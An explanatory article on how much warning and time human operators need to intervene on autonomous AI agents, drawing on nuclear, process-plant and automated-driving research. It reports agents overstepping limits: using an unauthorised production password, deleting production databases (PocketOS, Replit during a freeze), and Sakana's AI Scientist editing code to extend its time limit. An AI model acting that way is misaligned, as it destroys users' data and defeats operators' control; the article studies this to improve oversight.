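# Operator oversight of autonomous agents: how much time and warning a person needs to intervene

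## What operators, autonomous agents and alerts are

Operator oversight means that a person supervises a machine that acts by itself and can stop or correct it. Pilots do this with autopilots, nurses with infusion pumps, and control-room staff with refineries. Programmers and office workers now do it with AI agents, which are programs that combine a language model with tools such as files, databases and web browsers. A user can state a goal in plain language and leave the steps to the agent.

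In a hypothetical example, an engineer at a small company asks a coding agent to remove unused tables from a test copy of the company's database. At 14:00 the agent's login to the test copy expires. The agent finds another password in the project files and carries on, but that password opens the production database, which customers use. At 14:06 a monitoring program sends an alert to the engineer's phone saying that an agent has a session open on production with permission to delete data. At 14:09 the agent deletes the table of customer orders. The engineer had three minutes to read the alert and cut off the agent's access, so she would be too late if she were in a meeting until 14:10.

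The engineer is the operator, the person who is responsible for supervising the system and can stop or correct it. The coding agent is an autonomous agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions without approval for each one. The message at 14:06 is the alert, and cutting off the access is the intervention. Whether her three minutes are enough depends on how long she needs to intervene.

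Real cases have gone faster. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary.

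### Supervisory control

The engineer's role has an older name, "supervisory control". *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, uses the term for the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The report takes the term from the office, where a supervisor gives staff general directions, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and then summarise what happened for the supervisor. The relationship is much the same when a computer replaces the staff. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing.

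In its strict sense, the term means that the computer responds to new information by itself, while the person gives only blanket authorisation and occasional adjustments. In a looser sense, it also covers a computer that only translates commands or condenses data for display. AI agents fit the strict sense. When the agent in the episode met an obstacle, it got round it by looking for a second password, which nobody had told it to do.

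Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps. The engineer plans the clean-up, instructs the agent, monitors the run, intervenes if she must, and learns something for next time. Monitoring and small adjustments repeat quickly, intervening and giving new instructions take longer, and learning feeds back into planning only at long intervals. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* adds the step of diagnosing the problem between monitoring and intervening. This step is easy to leave out of a time budget, but an engineer who reads "session open on production" still has to work out whether a colleague authorised it.

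Sheridan and Hennessy note that a supervisor cannot be aware of all events in a complex system at once, and might not be able to weigh them all even with full information. Supervision is therefore intermittent, and the system has to alert the person when something needs attention.

### In the loop and on the loop

An operator who approves a system's output is usually said to be "in the loop", and one who monitors the system and can intervene is "on the loop" (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar at the German computer-science centre Dagstuhl). The engineer was on the loop, so the deletion would go ahead unless she stopped it. If she had been in the loop, the agent would have stopped and asked her before running the delete command.

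The two arrangements differ in what happens when the operator doesn't respond. With the operator in the loop, the agent waits for an answer and the company loses some time, whereas with the operator on the loop, the agent keeps running after an unanswered alert. For a database, waiting is nearly always the less harmful mistake. Waiting may not be possible for a car at speed, and the Dagstuhl working group on driving left time-critical decisions to the vehicle and asked whether a safe state exists for it.

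Approval may not provide real oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that some systems include a person only as a formality, with no real provision for that person's judgement. An agent that asks before every step also saves its user little work, as Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drawing on their fieldwork on coding agents in a biology laboratory. Products therefore require approval for only some actions, and typically let users choose which ones.

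### Oversight and control

Writers on AI use "oversight" and "control" loosely, and those who define them disagree. Langer and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk. For Manheim and Homewood, control is operational and happens before or during the action, as when software limits the agent or a person presses stop. Oversight belongs to management and policy, or comes after the event, as in an audit or accident review. By these definitions, the engineer who cuts off the agent at 14:08 exercises control, and the manager who asks on Monday how the agent got the password exercises oversight. The distinction isn't strict, since Manheim and Homewood also use "active oversight" for people who monitor in real time.

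From here on, "oversight" has the Dagstuhl meaning, which is more useful for a question about minutes. "Control" is the power to change what the system does. A person can have the duty to oversee a system without having that power. Manheim and Homewood make the same point in their own terms, saying that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some control. Langer and colleagues name four conditions for an effective overseer: access to the relevant facts, causal power over the system, self-control and fitting intentions. An engineer who reads the 14:06 alert on a train, with no way to log in, meets every condition except causal power and so cannot prevent the loss of the table at 14:09.

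An instruction does not give an operator control if the agent can break it. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a coding platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", a standing order not to change production systems. The deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) based its story on posts by Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the tool. If his account is right, the agent could still change the database during the freeze, and the operator would have had control only by removing the agent's write access.

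### Alarms, early warnings and status messages

Messages to an operator call for different responses. Process plants have the strictest definition of an alarm. The industry standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, quoted in the consultancy exida's *When is an "alarm" not an alarm*, define it as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. Exida blames part of the overload in control rooms on plants that send every message through the alarm display, even those that need no action.

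An early warning concerns harm that has not happened yet. *Early warning system*, from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), describes the purpose of such a system as letting people take timely action before a hazardous event. A status message reports normal progress and requires no response.

| Message | What it reports | Example from the invented episode |
|---|---|---|
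| Status message | Normal progress | 13:55: four unused tables removed from the test copy |
| Early warning | Harm is likely and still avoidable | 14:06: agent session open on production, with rights to delete |
| Alarm | Something is wrong now | 14:09: table of customer orders no longer exists |

The same message can be an alarm about one harm and an early warning about another. At 14:06 the agent had already accessed something it should not have, so the message was an alarm about the agent's access but an early warning about harm to the table. Anyone who claims that a monitor "warns early" therefore has to say which harm the warning comes before.

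Early warnings tend to get low priority in the systems that deliver them. According to a technical report on alarm methods, available through GlobalSpec, notifications from predictive models in process plants are often not treated as alarms, partly because they lack immediate urgency. This is reasonable, but it means that the warnings that give operators the most time to act may be the easiest to miss.

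FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), the US rule on flight-crew alerts, instead sorts alerts by urgency. A "warning" requires the crew to notice and respond immediately, a "caution" requires them to notice immediately and respond afterwards, and an "advisory" requires them to notice and may require a later response. So a cockpit "warning" is closer to a plant's alarm than to a flood warning.

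The word "alert" also has more than one meaning. In process-plant standards, it means an abnormal condition that falls short of an alarm. The US Department of Transportation, in guidance on cockpit equipment, uses it for every message meant to attract the pilot's attention. The broader meaning suits AI agents better, because their makers have no settled ranking of messages. The process-plant term "prompt" is also useful for agents. It means a notification that needs a timely response but belongs to normal operation, such as a request for authorisation. An agent's request for permission to run a command is a prompt in this sense. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) extends such terms from operators to people in other roles.

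### Sudden failure, gradual decline and hidden error

How much a message can help depends on how the failure unfolds.

In a sudden failure, harm follows the first visible sign almost at once. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, an alert to a person could not have done much in nine seconds. Engineers have long accepted that some machinery is too fast for people to oversee. Manheim and Homewood cite fuel injection in cars, which designers keep safe with fixed limits set in advance. However, the OECD entry traces the PocketOS deletion to a misreading of a routine task, so someone looking at the agent's plan might have seen an earlier sign. In that case, the failure was sudden only to someone watching the database.

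Gradual decline leaves a person more time to intervene. For example, an agent misreads a file or makes a wrong assumption about the user's goal, then builds on the mistake. Passi and Singh observe that small early failures like these can compound during a run until they are serious or irreversible. With each step, the problem becomes easier to see but harder to undo. Alerts are most useful in these cases, which include the invented episode, where nine minutes pass between the agent's mistake and the loss.

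A hidden error causes no visible trouble when it happens and surfaces later, if at all. Passi and Singh report a laboratory example in which researchers asked an agent to compare the movement of fruit flies with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one heavily labelled fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly's speeds were close to the group's, so the answer passed because it was within the permitted tolerance. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed how the agent had produced the number.

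The other example is an indexing error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible, so a monitor that waits for something abnormal has nothing to detect. The harm may still be preventable for days or weeks, until somebody relies on the result, but only if a person or a purpose-built check looks for the error.

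### Hits, misses and false alarms

A monitoring program can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, depending on whether the agent is in trouble and whether the program sounds an alert. If the agent is in trouble, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. If the agent is healthy, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is the correct result.

Most monitors measure how suspicious an action is and send an alert when that measure reaches a threshold. Suppose the engineer's monitor rates each command for danger. With a low threshold, she gets alerts for almost every risky command, but also for many harmless ones. With a high threshold, she gets few alerts, but the monitor will eventually miss a dangerous command like the one at 14:06. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. To reduce both, the monitor needs better information, such as whether a person authorised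 the production password.

The fly laboratory also used a simple threshold. To tell whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging, a researcher drew a line at 20 on the graph of the leg's speed and counted the leg as swinging when the speed was above it. Noise alone could push the raw curve back and forth across the line, so the researcher smoothed the curve first. Designers of alerts can do something similar by requiring several bad readings in a row before the alert sounds. This reduces false alarms but delays the alert, because the monitor has to wait for the later readings.

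Counts of hits and misses don't show whether an alert came in time. An alert at 14:08:50 would count as a hit, even though the table would still be lost.

Aviation regulators treat false alarms as a hazard in their own right. The FAA rule requires designers to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts and to give crews a way to silence the attention-getting part of a faulty alert. The silencing control must not be so easy to reach that a pilot could use it by habit.

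### Why the evidence comes from older fields

Research on people who supervise AI agents is young, but decades of work on cockpits, cars, hospital wards and control rooms has studied the same arrangement, in which a machine mostly runs itself and a person must notice trouble and step in. Sheridan and Hennessy already applied supervisory control to aircraft, ships, chemical plants and robots. One Dagstuhl working group reviewed attention, workload, training and bias in the oversight of AI, and described the list as "old human factors wine in a new bottle". The findings about people should carry over fairly well, since the people are the same, but it is more doubtful that the findings about machines will, in at least three respects.

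Agents can act faster than the physical systems that operators supervise. The inertia of a refinery or an aircraft usually gives its operators some time to respond, but a delete command has no such delay. Even when an agent runs for minutes, it can produce steps faster than a person can read them. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of code changes in complex systems is not meaningful, because even the developers often do not understand the effects.

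Agents' faults are also less well catalogued than those of industrial equipment. A plant engineer can list the ways a pump fails and attach an alarm to each, but Passi and Singh write that users of agents supervise without knowing where the failure points are. It is hard to set an alarm for a fault nobody has thought of. For example, when Sakana AI tested its "AI Scientist", a system for automating research, some experiments ran over their time limit, and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster.

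Operators are often ordinary users. Airlines train their pilots for the alerts they will meet, and the EU's AI Act similarly requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for the job. Langer and colleagues note that private end-users have no such duty. Yet companies present these users as the safeguard. In a 2025 announcement quoted by Passi and Singh, OpenAI told users of ChatGPT's agent mode that "you're always in control". Response times measured on airline pilots are probably closer to the best an ordinary user could manage than to a typical user's.

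## Time available and time needed for an intervention

To decide whether they can rely on a person to act in time, fire engineers, nuclear regulators and chemical companies compare the time available before the hazard causes harm with the time the person needs. The same comparison works for an engineer supervising a coding agent.

### From the fault to the harm deadline

The invented episode from the previous section needs only a few more clock times to show the whole sequence.

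| Time | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Fault | The agent uses a password that nobody told it to use |
| 14:01 | First detectable sign | The production database logs a new session |
| 14:06 | Alert | The monitor sends a message to the engineer's phone |
| 14:07 | Noticing | She reads the message |
| 14:08 | Understanding | She finds that no colleague authorised the session |
| 14:08:30 | Deciding | She chooses to cut off the agent's access |
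| 14:09 | Harm deadline | The agent deletes the table of customer orders |
| 14:09:30 | Acting | She revokes the password |
| 14:10 | Effect | The session closes |

The harm deadline is the moment after which nobody can prevent or undo a given harm. The intervention window runs from the first detectable sign to that deadline, which here is eight minutes. The lead time, or time available, starts only with the alert and lasts three minutes. The time needed runs from the alert until the intervention has taken effect, and the engineer takes four minutes. The margin is the difference:

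margin = lead time − time needed = 3 − 4 = −1 minute

A negative margin means the intervention comes too late. In this case, most of the delay came from the monitor, which took five of the eight minutes to send an alert. If the alert had come at 14:02, the engineer, working at the same speed, would have finished with three minutes to spare.

The time needed for an intervention includes the wait for it to take effect. The engineer revokes the password at 14:09:30, but the open session stays open for another half minute. *Safety Related Operator Action*, a study by Bott and Haas from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, counts this wait as a separate delay in nuclear plants. Even if an operator starts a cooling pump promptly, the water takes time to bring the temperature down.

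### Fire escape and process alarms

Fire engineers compare the available safe egress time with the required safe egress time, both measured from ignition. The available time ends when smoke, heat or toxic gas makes the way out impassable. The required time runs until the occupants have reached safety, so it includes detecting the fire, sounding the alarm, the delay before people begin to leave, and the walk out. A design passes if the available time exceeds the required time by a margin that allows for errors in the estimates. No single number of minutes would suit every building, because a theatre and a warehouse differ in how fast they fill with smoke and how fast people can leave them.

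The margin is the same whether the clock starts at ignition or at the alert. Starting at ignition adds the detection time to both the time available and the time needed, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Measured from the fault at 14:00, the engineer had nine minutes and needed ten, so she was still one minute late.

Process plants work out the time available for an intervention starting from the process safety time. The industry standard IEC 61511 defines this as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event if no safety function acts. The operator gets only part of this time. The alarm standard ISA-18.2 separately defines the allowable response time as the longest time between the alarm and the operator's corrective action that still avoids the consequence.

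Suppose a valve sticks open and the tank behind it will overflow in 30 minutes. The level alarm sounds after 12 minutes, and liquid keeps arriving for 3 minutes after the operator shuts a second valve. The operator therefore has 30 − 12 − 3 = 15 minutes to respond. If responding takes 20 minutes, engineers can set the alarm at a lower level, which gives more time but also more false alarms, or install a valve that closes automatically. The allowable time differs between alarms, so it has to be calculated for each one.

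### How nuclear plants test the time needed

Nuclear regulators also specify how a plant should show that its staff are quick enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) covers work outside the control room during a fire, such as opening a valve by hand. Its "available time" runs from the cue for the action to the harm, which is the same as lead time. The time needed consists of diagnosis time, for examining the evidence and deciding, and implementation time, for fetching tools, travelling, doing the job and checking that it worked.

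The NRC calls an action preventive when it needs no diagnosis beyond locating the fire. The crew then protects certain equipment, as the procedure requires, whether or not it shows any damage. A company could adopt a similar rule for its agents and revoke the access of any unexplained production session before investigating it. The engineer would then have skipped the minute and a half she spent understanding and deciding, and would have intervened with 30 seconds to spare.

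The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. An action that a crew completes in time on one attempt out of three is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. To show feasibility, the plant times a randomly chosen crew. It should not pick the most recently trained people or lay out their tools beforehand. The equivalent at a software company would be an unannounced test alert at lunchtime, because an engineer who is waiting for the alert will respond faster than usual.

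Even a realistic drill is easier than a real fire, in which the crew may meet a locked door, a stiff handwheel or smoke, or struggle to talk through breathing masks. In 2004 an expert panel working for the NRC estimated how much time such difficulties would add. In one exercise, two workers and the control room secured a cooling system. The drill time was 24 minutes, and the six experts' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. In a harder version, where the fire had already closed three valves, the drill time was 32 minutes and the estimates ranged from 43 to 60 minutes.

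The panel settled on a factor of at least two, so a job that takes 20 minutes in a drill should have at least 40 minutes available. Part of the extra time lets the crew notice and correct their own mistakes. The factor came from work on a regulation that NRC later abandoned, and NRC warns against treating it as a fixed requirement. It has some basis in structured guesses by people who know the work, but it does not come from measurements of crews in fires.

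Nuclear plants have sometimes claimed operator response times they could not support. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes a new procedure at Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey for switching the source of emergency cooling water after a leak. The plant assumed 11.3 minutes for the switch. NRC found too little evidence that operators could manage it in the worst case, when one valve failed to close automatically. The training simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the timed trials left out the extra steps it would require. The plant's analysis also left out credible operator errors.

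### The ten-minute and thirty-minute rules

Regulators also set minimum times that apply however fast the crew is. Bott and Haas describe an unwritten "ten-minute rule" in the US, under which a design could not depend on the operator in the first ten minutes of an accident. The first draft of a written standard followed in 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, voted against it and suggested much longer times, such as an hour. A version released for trial in 1976 set 10 minutes for the least severe accidents it covered and 20 minutes for the two more severe classes. This time was for recovering from the initial stress, diagnosing the event and planning a response. The drafters acknowledged they had no data to justify the values, but they wanted to give designers a consistent basis.

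The draft became the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, the 1984 edition gave simple timing rules for choosing, early in a design, between operator action and automatic protection. Doubts about the standard's basis continued. In 1995 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises NRC, opposed using the 1994 edition to settle the question because the technical basis was not available for review, according to the committee's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the times.

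Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors, in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), to expect safety systems that need no human help for about 30 minutes. ONR acknowledges that this figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators take. It is meant to make designers install large enough automatic systems, on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives example minimums of 30 minutes for the control room and 60 minutes for work elsewhere in the plant.

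NRC's *Item B-17* quantified the same premise in 1982. Its analysts assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. They used these rates in a cost-benefit estimate whose uncertainties they described as very large.

Under ONR's 30-minute rule, a safety case may not count on the crew starting to act before minute 30. If a crew needs 18 minutes to diagnose a fault and 5 minutes to act, the earliest the safety case can count on the action finishing is minute 35. If the safety system must start by minute 45, that leaves a margin of 10 minutes, in addition to the 12 minutes between the end of the diagnosis and minute 30. If diagnosis took 40 minutes, the action would start at minute 40 and finish exactly at the limit.

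The starting point matters for a fixed minimum time, but not when time needed is subtracted from time available. ONR counts from when the operator has an indication that the safety system is needed, whereas the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the event that started the problem. If a fault takes ten minutes to show up, a 30-minute minimum gives the operator 30 minutes to respond under ONR's rule but only 20 under the European one. A reviewer marking up a draft for NRC in 2008 asked, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" The same question applies to reports of how quickly people respond to AI agents.

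ONR accepts shorter times for simple jobs. A crane driver is already at the controls, can see the few things that might go wrong, and responds to all of them by stopping the crane. Stopping an AI agent is similar if stopping is always safe and the operator is already watching, but less so if she is away or has to work out which of several agents opened the session.

The round numbers should not carry over to software, because they reflect the complexity of reactors, and even ONR accepts that they may have limited value in simpler facilities. The reasoning behind them carries over better, since an engineer woken by an alert also needs time to understand what is happening. A designer who followed that reasoning would give the agent automatic protection for the early period and let the operator take over afterwards.

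### Why average response times mislead

A margin calculated from a typical response time can look comfortable even when many responses would be late. Suppose the median time needed, across many alerts and engineers, is 4 minutes. With 5 minutes available, the median response has a minute to spare, but up to half of the responses could still take longer than 5 minutes.

In this invented example the times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. No response takes less than zero minutes, and a few take very long. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8, which puts about two-thirds of the responses between 1.8 and 8.9 minutes. The share that misses a deadline of D minutes is

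share late = 1 − Φ( ln(D / 4) / 0.8 )

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a 10-minute deadline, ln(10 / 4) is 0.916, and dividing by 0.8 gives 1.145. About 13% of the bell curve lies above that value, so 13% of responses are late.

| Time available | Share of responses that come too late |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 64% |
| 5 minutes | 39% |
| 8 minutes | 19% |
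| 10 minutes | 13% |
| 20 minutes | 2% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6% |

The time available should be judged by the probability that the time needed is shorter, not by the mean time needed. Slow responses raise the mean to 5.5 minutes, but even with 6 minutes available, 31% of responses would be late.

Applying a factor of two like the NRC panel's to the median gives 8 minutes and leaves 19% of responses late. If the standard deviation were 0.3 instead of 0.8, only 1% would be late. A factor of two may therefore be reasonable for drilled crews whose times vary little, but it would be too small for a varied group of ordinary users.

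The spread also affects which improvement is worth making. With 10 minutes available, halving the median response time to 2 minutes cuts late responses from 13% to 2%, and halving the spread to 0.4 cuts them to 1%. With 5 minutes available, halving the median cuts them from 39% to 13%, but halving the spread cuts them only to 29%. The typical response therefore has to get faster when time is short, but with more time the problem is the occasional very slow response. A second person on call may then help more than extra training for the first.

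The example understates how often operators fail to respond in time, because it assumes that the deadline is known and that everyone eventually responds. Operators rarely know exactly when an agent will do damage. If the time available also varies, with a median of 10 minutes and a log standard deviation of 0.5, late responses rise from 13% to 17%, assuming the time available is unrelated to the time needed. The share is higher still if the faults that are hardest to understand also do their damage fastest. If 5% of alerts never reach anybody, 7% of alerts get no timely response even with 20 minutes available, and extra time cannot bring that figure below 5%.

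Nuclear analysts have used distributions of operator response times for decades. *Safety-related operator actions*, a later report from Oak Ridge and the company General Physics, proposed a computer model that produces a probability distribution of the time operators take to complete an action correctly. The method in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* starts from a median response time and adds the time to carry out the action. There is no such distribution for people overseeing AI agents. The median of 4 minutes and the spread of 0.8 only illustrate the arithmetic, and the next section covers measured response times.

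### Hard cases for the definitions

**The first wrong act is irreversible.** If the delete call was the first detectable sign at PocketOS, the intervention window was nine seconds at most, and an alert sent after the deletion would have had a negative lead time. The window would have been longer if the agent's plan had been the first sign. Its length therefore depends on both what the agent does and what people monitor, so anyone who quotes a window should say which signal opens it.

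The operator's intervention may be irreversible too. An engineer who stops an agent halfway through moving a database might leave both copies unusable. The 1976 draft standard set times for completing the right action but, as Bott and Haas note, did not address the irreversible consequences of a wrong one. The 1984 edition, as NRC quotes it, allows an operator to perform a safety action only if one wrong manipulation would not take the plant beyond its design requirements. A stop button for agents should meet a similar requirement, since people will press it in a hurry.

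**Data goes bad slowly while backups expire.** On the afternoon of 1 March, an agent begins writing wrong values into a dataset. The company makes a backup every midnight and deletes it after 30 days, so the last clean copy disappears at the start of 31 March, which is the harm deadline for permanent loss. If an analyst spots the error on 25 March, she has less than six days, and she may need longer than that to find out when the corruption began. But she can tell the backup system to stop deleting copies, which takes a minute and postpones the deadline for as long as she needs to investigate.

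There is also a definite deadline only for restoring the data from backup, not for preventing damage. Restoring the clean copy on 25 March discards more than three weeks of legitimate changes, so part of the harm has already happened by then. If somebody can recalculate the values from other records, the loss may not be permanent even in April.

**The harm can be stopped but not undone.** Suppose an agent is sending private information to the wrong customers at 10 emails a minute, with 600 in the queue. The monitor raises an alert after one minute and the operator needs four more to stop the agent, so 50 emails go out and she stops 550. If the harm is defined as any customer receiving a wrong email, she had already failed before the alert. It is more useful to give each email its own deadline and count how many she stops. The mean response time is the right figure here because the damage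 grows in proportion to the time. With the lognormal times above, the mean is 5.5 minutes, so on average about 55 emails go out after the alert, on top of the 10 sent before it.

**The window can be counted in actions.** Suppose an agent will overwrite the only copy of a file 12 actions from now, and the operator needs 4 minutes to intervene. If the agent takes one action every 30 seconds, she has 6 minutes. If it takes one every 2 seconds, she has 24 seconds, and the agent would complete 120 actions in the time she needs. A faster model can therefore make oversight harder without making any new kind of mistake. Counting actions is useful for comparing runs at different speeds, but the count must be converted to minutes before it can be compared with the time the operator needs. The conversion should use the agent's speed at that point in the run, because an agent that has spent an hour waiting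 for tests may then issue a dozen commands at once.

### When oversight is only nominal

Companies often point to a human overseer as a protection. When the time needed exceeds the time available, there is a simple argument that the overseer protects nobody:

1. An operator prevents a harm only if the intervention takes effect before the harm deadline.
2. The operator cannot begin to intervene before the alert.
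3. For a particular agent and harm, the time needed is longer than the time from the alert to the deadline.
4. The operator therefore cannot prevent that harm.
5. Oversight that exists to prevent a harm and cannot do so is oversight in name only.

Premise 1 follows from the definitions. Premise 2 holds for an engineer who waits for an alert, but an operator who watches the run may notice a problem before the monitor detects it, and one who reads the plan may notice it before the run starts. The argument therefore applies most clearly to people who supervise by alert, and this kind of supervision also accounts for most of the labour saved.

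Premise 3 is seldom true of every response. With 3 minutes available and the lognormal times above, 36% of responses would arrive in time. An operator who saves the table about one time in three is worth having, although a company would be wrong to describe her as the safeguard. The argument holds fully only when even the fastest responses are too slow, as they were at PocketOS.

Premise 5 is the most open to dispute, because an operator who is too late to prevent the first harm may still limit the next. The engineer who closes the session at 14:10 is too late to save the orders table, but she saves the customer accounts if the agent would have deleted them at 14:12. She can also restore the service and find out how the agent got the password. Her oversight is therefore more than nominal, and an argument that concludes she is useless goes too far.

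The objection is right about the operator, but she still does not protect the orders table. Each harm has its own deadline, so one person can provide real oversight of the customer accounts and only nominal oversight of the orders. The objection matters most when the damage is spread over time, as with the misdirected emails, where 550 out of 600 can still be stopped. It matters little when an agent does nearly all its damage in one call. The company then needs an automatic limit on what the agent can do, or an approval gate that blocks the call until somebody has answered.

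Having more time than an intervention needs does not prove that the operator will succeed. ONR cautions that available time is never the only influence on operators' performance. Other influences it lists include training, procedures and the design of the controls.

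## How long people take to respond once alerted

The engineer in the invented episode needed four minutes from the alert until the session closed, while published response times are often only two or three seconds. Drivers and pilots do respond faster than someone with a phone in her pocket, but much of the difference comes from when researchers stop timing.

### What counts as a response

An operator's response to an alert has four parts. Her first reaction, such as looking up, shows that she has noticed the alert. She resumes control when she first uses the controls. She regains understanding when she knows what is wrong and what is likely to happen next. The fourth part is taking the correct action, which is the one that prevents the harm.

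People can act on an alert before or after they understand its cause. A driver may take the wheel before she knows why the car alerted her, whereas an engineer usually investigates first.

Driving studies mostly time only the first two parts. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) measured the time until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that researchers disagree about when to stop timing. Some stop when the driver's hands return to the wheel, and others at the first deliberate input. A common threshold for deliberate input is a steering wheel turn of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal movement of more than 10%.

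Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied how fast people took over, not how well. They cite experiments in which drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A driver who swerves into an occupied lane after 1.5 seconds has a shorter takeover time than one who checks her mirror and changes lanes safely after 3 seconds.

### Drivers taking back control

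Researchers on automated driving call the lead time the "time budget" and the time until the driver's first input the "takeover time". Zhang and colleagues collected 129 experiments in which a total of 4,556 participants had to take over from an automated car. Across 520 averages from different experimental conditions, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The averages had a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than these averages do. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so they didn't need to hurry.

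Many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what speeds drivers up or slows them down.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Looking at another task, hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert (few studies) | 1.19 s slower |
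| An alert instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert only (few studies) | 1.41 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |

The type of alert affects response time mainly when one of the options is a light or message that a busy driver can overlook. For a driver holding a phone, putting it down adds more delay than looking away from it, because moving the hands back to the controls takes longer than noticing the alert. Age had no consistent effect on response time.

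Drivers with more time take longer to respond, partly because they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel. Average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, raising the time budget from 5 to 7 seconds raised the average takeover time from 2.10 to 2.89 seconds, so drivers used about 40% of the extra time before their first input. Subtracting a response time measured under one deadline from a longer deadline therefore doesn't give a reliable margin.

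The spread can also be estimated. In the 14 experiments that reported both figures, the mean was 1.123 times the median. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, as in the previous section's example, the standard deviation σ of their logarithms follows from

mean / median = exp(σ² / 2)

which gives a σ of about 0.48, well below the 0.8 in that example. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median would be about 2.4 seconds, and roughly 1.4% of drivers would take more than 7 seconds to make any input. This is only a rough guide, because it treats very different experiments as one. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide how much time is safe. Crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and the averages leave out participants who never responded at all.

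Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and only five used a real car. Most participants took over several times, which made them faster. A driver alerted after months of trouble-free motorway trips is more like a participant taking over for the first time than one doing so for the second.

Shorter times also appear in reports from real cars. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. These people were probably test drivers who were already watching the road, so the overall average is a poor guide to how quickly a passenger absorbed in a film would respond.

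### How long it takes to drive well again

After the first input, the driver still has to avoid the obstacle. Liang and colleagues call the time left for this the "takeover buffer". They calculated it by subtracting the takeover times observed in ten studies from the time budgets those studies recommended. On average, the takeover took 2.65 seconds and the buffer was 6.00 seconds. By the studies' own standards, drivers therefore needed about 8.7 seconds in total, and takeover time made up less than a third of that. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies used different criteria for a good outcome.

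Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tested 57 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while the participant did a memory task, and an alert sounded 7 seconds before the car would reach a crash in its lane. Each participant did this nine times, across three levels of traffic and three levels of the memory task. Safety and comfort were best when the buffer, the time left after the participant's first input, was 5 to 6 seconds.

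But every participant had the same 7 seconds, so only those who responded within about 2 seconds had a buffer that long. Quick responders may also be better drivers, or may have had lighter traffic. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a slow driver would do equally well with a later deadline.

It also suggests that operators' own reports may not be a reliable measure of whether they had enough time. When the memory task was harder, participants came closer to a collision and felt less safe, but they did not report having significantly less time.

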